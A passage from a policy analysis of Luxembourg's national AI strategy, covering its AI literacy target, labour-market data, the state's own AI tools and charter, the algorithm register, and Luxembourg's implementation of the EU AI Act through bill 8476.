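The strategy aims for 1% of the population to have basic AI knowledge. That was about 6,800 people when the strategy came out, based on the population of 681,973 reported in STATEC's *En 2024, une croissance démographique ralentie par une faible fécondité* (2025).

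The course had been running since 2021, and more than 5,300 people had taken it by April 2025, according to Chronicle.lu (2025). The government was more than three-quarters of the way to its target before it published the strategy. In May 2026, Chronicle.lu (2026) reported a total of more than 7,600. Media and connectivity minister Elisabeth Margue said this was about 1.1% of the working-age population and exceeded the goal for 2030. It is actually 1.1% of the whole population, which was 690,959 in January 2026 according to Chronicle.lu (2026), so the working-age share is higher. Either way, Luxembourg has met the target four years early. The total does not show how many participants finished the course and earned the certificate.

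One percent was a low target. The European Commission reports that 43% of people in Luxembourg used generative AI in 2025, compared with an EU average of 33%, and 25% used it for work, compared with 15%. Most of these users have probably taught themselves, and a course that attracts one or two thousand people a year can do little to change that.

An online course is also unlikely to reach the people who most need help. In 2025, 62.4% of residents had at least basic digital skills, slightly more than in the EU as a whole but well short of the government's milestone of 71%. Among people with little formal education, the share was only 32%, below the EU's 38%. The government adopted a second action plan for digital inclusion in January 2026, with 95 initiatives and an outside expert to monitor them. Some initiatives are very small; one series of informal meetings for older people attracted 529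 participants in 2025. In-person help, often one to one, seems to work best for such groups, but it is slow and hard to expand.

### A chatbot that knows the curriculum

For schools, the Education Ministry plans training for teachers and heads, a central body to advise on legal and teaching questions, and a national platform with approved AI tools. It also wants AI and data literacy in the national curricula, which in 2019 the government had only promised to explore.

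The flagship project in education would build a database linking related topics across Luxembourg's many curricula. These curricula vary by school track, year group and language, and they are scattered across documents that are hard to compare. With the database, a teacher could find, for example, where climate change comes up in both geography and physics. An LLM connected to it would draft lesson plans and suggest how to adapt them for pupils of different abilities.

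A chatbot that can look up the curriculum should make fewer mistakes than a general one, though teachers will still have to check its answers. The strategy sets no accuracy standard. It is also vague about who will use the chatbot, which is for professionals in one passage but also for students in another.

### Jobs that nobody can count

The government admits in the strategy that it is "currently impossible to say how many people work in which occupation", let alone which skills are missing. Some of the data cover only residents, though a large part of the workforce commutes from France, Belgium and Germany. The social security records contain wrong occupations, some surveys take place only every few years, and administrations classify jobs differently.

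ADEM, the national employment agency, wants to use AI to get a better picture of the labour market. It could then steer jobseekers towards courses with good job prospects, offer training vouchers for scarce skills and show employers where to recruit abroad. The government does not explain how the tool would work. AI is good at sorting job advertisements or matching one classification to another, but it can't recover information that nobody recorded. If employers keep reporting the wrong occupations, the forecasts will be unreliable.

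Better data would help show how AI is affecting jobs. The government cites an International Labour Organization estimate that AI could enhance 13.4% of jobs worldwide and put 5.1% at risk. It also expects demand for software engineers with AI skills to grow as the technology makes them more productive.

According to the European Commission, 5,420 people left jobs in Luxembourg's IT sector between June 2024 and June 2025, and 5,130 started jobs there. The vacancies that IT employers reported to ADEM fell by 68% between June 2022 and the end of 2025. STATEC, which the Commission cites, found that AI was more likely to replace lower-skilled IT workers and to strengthen the position of specialists. AI is unlikely to be the only cause of the decline, and the share of IT specialists in total employment rose from 8.0% to 8.7% in 2025. Still, the government did not give enough evidence for its optimism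 about programmers.

Haas reports that in the summer of 2025 people tended to see AI as an opportunity, especially the young and the highly educated. People in the occupations most exposed to AI were also more likely than others to see it that way.

The unions have concentrated on access to training. In February 2026 OGBL and LCGB (2026), two of the country's main unions, called for investment in upskilling and an individual right to training, among demands that also covered subcontracting and equal pay. Such a right would go further than the strategy, because none of the strategy's nine actions on skills entitles employees to time off for a course. An employee whose employer refuses time off may have to study in the evening. The Chamber of Employees, which represents workers and pensioners, has helped ADEM set up an online programme in basic office software. The programme has trained 750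 jobseekers since 2025 and is to train another 750 by June 2027.

On 12 March 2026, ten months after the strategy came out, Prime Minister Luc Frieden and seven other members of the government met representatives of employees, the civil service and businesses to discuss AI. According to the Luxembourg government's *Trilateral Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they agreed that the country needs a comprehensive study of how AI affects productivity, jobs, training and education, and that this would require much better data, ideally in real time. The government announced no deadline or budget for the study, and no new measures on jobs or training.

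## How is the state to use AI, and under what rules?

The Luxembourg state also wants to use AI in its own offices, to sort documents, look for tax fraud and make laws easier to read. The rules for public AI matter more than most because people who distrust the tax office's AI can't switch to another office, as they could switch banks.

In its strategy, the Luxembourg government sets five principles for AI in public administration:

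- **Human-centred:** AI must serve citizens and respect their fundamental rights, with effective controls.
- **Performance and sustainability:** AI should keep improving both internal work and services to residents and businesses.
- **Transparency and explainability:** officials must be able to show the reasoning behind decisions that AI supports.
- **Inclusion:** anyone who develops or selects AI systems for the state must have training in avoiding discrimination.
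- **Governance, ethics and regulation:** legal, technical and ethical experts from several ministries should help staff manage the risks.

Transparency will be the hardest to achieve. The government wants it especially for deep learning, but even the developers of such systems often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. An official can explain why she accepted the model's suggestion, but not necessarily why the model made it.

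The government also has seven objectives: to improve residents' dealings with officials, speed up internal work, base decisions on better data analysis, fund innovative projects, train staff, support models for the Luxembourgish language, and set up a public register of the algorithms the administration uses. The register is the only one that an outsider could confirm as done or not done.

### The state's own AI supplier

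Most of this work falls to the Government IT Centre (CTIE), which had 650 staff and an annual budget of €192 million in 2024, according to Luxtoday's *The digitalisation of Luxembourg's public sector is gathering pace*. CTIE provides shared infrastructure and a choice of AI models, which ministries can adapt alone or with its help. This should save each ministry from solving the same security and legal problems again. A new competence centre follows developments in AI and trains CTIE's teams.

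CTIE also offers AI assistants that summarise, translate and draft texts. Officials could do the same with free online tools, but might then hand confidential files to a foreign company. CTIE's contracts with its providers set conditions for security and confidentiality.

The government showed the results at its annual eGovDay on 25 June 2026. RTL Lëtzebuerg's *eGovDay* (2026) reported that, after a test phase, state employees could now use the new AI tools, including a chatbot. CTIE runs them in the state's own data centres. Its director, Patrick Houtsch, wants to build AI into administrative procedures next. When a resident sends in a document, for example, AI could identify its type and check whether it is complete. Later, residents are to use AI themselves when dealing with the administration.

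At the same event, the government presented letzdata.lu, a catalogue of public-sector data. Any person or organisation can apply to use the data for statistics, education, research or policy evaluation, according to the digitalisation ministry (Tageblatt, *eGovDay*, 2026). The 2025 strategy also lists training and testing AI as a permitted purpose.

### From old land registers to tax fraud

The Land Registry has two of the clearest projects. UrbIA is meant to transcribe handwritten land registers so that staff can find property titles from before 1972 more easily. The registry already uses EXTOPIA to recognise buildings in aerial photographs and update its building databases. Mistakes in either can cause trouble for an owner, but staff can check the results against the original page or photograph.

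The Inland Revenue is developing models to forecast revenue and detect fraud. A fraud model typically learns from past cases and picks out tax returns that resemble them. Its mistakes are harder to notice than a forecasting model's, because it learns only from cases that inspectors investigated. If they mostly checked restaurants, the model may keep flagging restaurants. The strategy does not explain how the Inland Revenue will test for this.

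The Competition Authority and the research institute LIST are developing a tool that searches large quantities of documents for suspicious patterns. Investigators will still make the legal assessment. Work on a prototype began in September 2026, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Collaboration to Accelerate Competition Investigations in Luxembourg* (2026). LIST will compare the reliability of several kinds of AI, and the project will measure the time and effort the tool saves and the quality of its results. Other state projects would benefit from similar measurements.

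### 4LM, a language model for the law

The government has several groups of users in mind for 4LM, its planned LLM for legal texts:

- **Officials** would use it to draft laws and check them against European law.
- **Judges and lawyers** would use it to find and interpret legal texts.
- **Companies** would get tools to work out which rules apply to them and automate part of their compliance work.
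- **Residents** would get a chatbot, translations and summaries in plain language.

Language is a particular difficulty. Parliament passes laws in French, and only the French text is binding, but officials and courts may also use German and Luxembourgish. Many residents speak none of the three well. A model may handle the French text competently and still misinterpret a question in Luxembourgish, because there is little Luxembourgish text to train it on. The government says that including Luxembourgish in generative AI requires at least two million words, about the length of twenty novels. That might help adapt an existing model, but the largest models are trained on trillions of words. The European language consortium that Luxembourg has joined should help.

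Laws also change, and a model that learned a statute during training will keep reproducing the old version after parliament amends it. 4LM would be safer if it searched the current legal texts for each question and linked to the article it used. The strategy mentions this technique for an economic diplomacy tool, but for 4LM it describes only training a model.

Even with good sources, 4LM could mistranslate an exception or leave it out of a summary. A resident who relied on the summary would have little defence, because the French text would still apply. The strategy sets no accuracy standard, budget or completion date for 4LM. The project's current status is unclear. Neither RTL's report on the eGovDay nor the press account of a government digital committee meeting in December 2026 mentions it.

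### A charter for officials

The state's AI charter is in the Ministry for Digitalisation's *Lignes directrices pour l'utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle dans l'Administration centrale*. It covers central government staff and adopts the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group published in 2019: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

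The charter makes employees fully responsible for anything they produce with AI, and they have to check that it is accurate. They should avoid tools that the administration has not provided, even on private devices that they use for work. For the approved tools, the permitted data depend on where the tool runs:

| Tool | Where it runs | Permitted data |
|---|---|---|
| **Le Chat** (Mistral's chatbot), without web search | CTIE | Any |
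| **Le Chat**, with web search | CTIE, but searches use the public cloud | No personal or sensitive data |
| **Mistral Code**, for programmers | CTIE | Any |
| **AI agents for SharePoint**, for internal websites | CTIE | Any |
| **Agent as a service** | CTIE | Any |
| **Copilot** (Microsoft's assistant) | Public cloud | No personal or sensitive data |

Data-protection law and professional secrecy still apply where the rules use the word "any". The rule for Le Chat is probably the easiest to break by accident, because what an employee may type into the chatbot changes when web search is switched on.

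The charter is much less firm on transparency. Employees must follow it, but it says only that text written entirely by AI for the public "would merit" a label. It uses the same soft wording for official decisions to which a high-risk AI system has contributed, where residents most need to know that AI was involved.

RTL also reported that the charter forbids leaving decisions that directly affect citizens to AI alone. The published guidelines require human checks but do not state this ban explicitly. European data-protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with legal effects, so residents have some protection. But a human check can become a formality if an official has hundreds of files to approve and the software is usually right.

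### The register of algorithms

Le Quotidien's *L'État se dote d'une charte IA* reported on 7 December 2026 that the public register of the administration's AI uses was online. Digitalisation minister Stéphanie Obertin had just discussed the register and the charter with the High Committee for Digital Transformation.

The government has therefore kept this promise, about a year and a half after making it. How useful the register is will depend on its detail. A taxpayer would learn very little from an entry that read only "fraud detection", and more from one that listed what data the system uses, who supplied it, and whether an official reviews each result. The tax office has a fair reason to keep some details secret, since a full list of warning signs would help people evade tax, but this doesn't justify hiding the system's existence or its error rate.

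### What the AI Act requires

The charter binds officials, whereas the EU's AI Act also binds companies. It sets duties according to the risk of each use:

- **Prohibited:** practices that the EU considers unacceptable, such as social scoring, which penalises people for their general behaviour.
- **High-risk:** systems that may significantly affect health, safety or fundamental rights, for example in recruitment or lending. They must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight, and pass an assessment before sale.
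- **Transparency duties:** a chatbot's users, for example, must know that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk:** most other software, with few or no new duties.

The same model can fall into different risk groups depending on its use. 4LM poses a fairly low risk when it translates a law for a resident, but it would probably count as high-risk if a judge used it to interpret the law in a case. The Inland Revenue's fraud models may not count as high-risk, because the EU's legislators wrote in the AI Act's preamble that systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as law-enforcement AI. For those models, the charter and the register may matter more than the Act.

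The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025. Most of its high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

### Bill 8476: many supervisors

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each country has to choose its supervisors and set penalties. Luxembourg's government introduced bill 8476 to do this on 23 December 2024. The bill divides the work among existing regulators instead of creating a new one for AI. The financial regulator, the CSSF, would supervise AI in financial services, and the insurance regulator would do the same for insurance. The audiovisual authority would handle certain transparency and media matters, according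 to Mondaq's *EU and Luxembourg update on the European harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The National Data Protection Commission (CNPD) would cover areas that have no regulator of their own and coordinate the other authorities.

A bank would thus deal with a regulator that already understands banking, but some AI systems operate in more than one sector. In July 2026 the Conseil d'État (2026), the council that reviews Luxembourg's draft laws, found several gaps in how such systems would be supervised.

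The Conseil d'État raised formal objections on three points. If the government does not resolve them, the Conseil can refuse to waive the second parliamentary vote that the constitution otherwise requires, which would delay the law by at least three months.

- **Complaints:** the bill does not settle who takes the lead when people complain to different authorities about the same AI system. Those authorities could then reach contradictory decisions or impose different penalties.
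- **Approving the inspectors:** two public bodies would share the job of authorising the organisations that assess high-risk systems, but the bill does not divide the work between them.
- **Making rules:** the bill would let some government departments issue regulations, a power that the constitution does not allow ordinary legislation to give them.

The Conseil d'État also threatened a formal objection unless the bill limits the CSSF's supervision to AI directly linked to financial services. The CSSF would then supervise a bank's credit-scoring software, but probably not its recruitment software. This limit is sensible, though it means one bank may have two AI supervisors.

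The bill also gives some tasks to a medicines agency that does not exist yet, and the Conseil d'État will not waive the second vote until the law creating that agency is in force. The Conseil found that about half of the bill's 22 articles contain provisions that merely repeat the AI Act.

Business groups were more positive. The Chambre de Commerce and Chambre des Métiers (2025), which represent commerce and the skilled trades, praised the government for acting earlier than most member states. They approved the bill on condition that it took account of their comments, and asked for capable authorities and attractive sandboxes. The industry federation FEDIL called for a pragmatic approach in its *Avis sur le projet de loi 8476 (implémentation AI Act)* (2025). The Conseil d'État lists opinions received from twelve bodies, including the CNPD, the Chamber of Employees and the bar association,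 but none from the national human rights commission.

Despite the early start, the bill was still before parliament more than eighteen months after the government introduced it. The latest known step is the Conseil d'État's opinion. The government will have to amend the text to meet the objections, but most of them concern who does what, so they should be fairly easy to resolve.

### Sandboxes and a bias test

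The CNPD has run a regulatory sandbox for data protection since 2024. Companies can use it to discuss a planned AI system with the regulator while the system is still easy to change. Bill 8476 would require the CNPD to run a sandbox under the AI Act too, and would allow other authorities to open their own. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith would be safe from fines under the AI Act during the trial, but still liable for any harm to others.

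In its July 2026 opinion, the Conseil d'État gave 2 August 2026 as the EU's deadline for having a national AI sandbox running. The deadline was about three weeks away, and the bill had not passed. The delay matters most to small companies, which can't easily pay lawyers to tell them which rules apply.

Developers can test their systems in LIST's technical AI sandbox, open since February 2024, but it offers no protection from a regulator. The sandbox includes the public ranking of social bias in LLMs. Such tests typically ask a model the same question many times, changing only the group of people it concerns. If a model recommends a loan for a young applicant but refuses one for an otherwise identical older applicant, age has probably influenced the answer.

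A public ranking makes models easier to compare, but it measures their answers to test questions, not their effect in a real office. A model that scores well could still discriminate once connected to a ministry's records. The government does not report the ranking's results in its strategy, and the charter does not instruct officials to consult them.

### An international convention

The government also wants to implement the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international agreement on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention mainly covers public authorities' use of AI, and requires countries to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe has developed a method, HUDERIA, for identifying uses of AI that could threaten these. A ministry could apply it before buying a system,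 while it is still easy to choose another.

The European Commission signed the convention for the EU in September 2024. In its strategy, the Luxembourg government describes the convention and its own part in the committee's work, but gives no national measures or dates. Prime Minister Luc Frieden also called for international rules at a UN meeting in July 2026 (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Highlights Trust-Based AI Governance at UN Dialogue*, 2026).

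### Light burdens or strict protection?

The government wants AI that people can trust and rules that burden companies as little as possible. It promises a "pragmatic implementation" of the AI Act and has chosen not to add national AI rules for finance.

There is a good case for keeping the compliance burden light. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand, so complicated rules favour large companies. AI systems may also fall under separate European laws on cybersecurity and financial resilience. If every regulator asks for its own version of the same documents, companies spend money on duplicates that make no one safer.

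The case for strict protection is strongest where people have no choice or can't see what went wrong. A rejected borrower may never learn that software misread her income. A lighter procedure would not have been worthwhile, even for the state, in the Netherlands, where the tax authority's risk-scoring software contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of parents who had claimed childcare benefits. Many fell into debt before the state admitted its mistakes.

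Luxembourg can't lower the AI Act's requirements, so it has less room to choose than the debate suggests. It can decide how quickly regulators answer questions, how many experts they employ and how often they inspect. Clear responsibilities would help companies and the people affected by their systems, so the gaps in bill 8476 are worth fixing even if that takes longer. Cutting inspections would be a false economy, particularly for a financial centre that advertises itself as a safe place for sensitive data.
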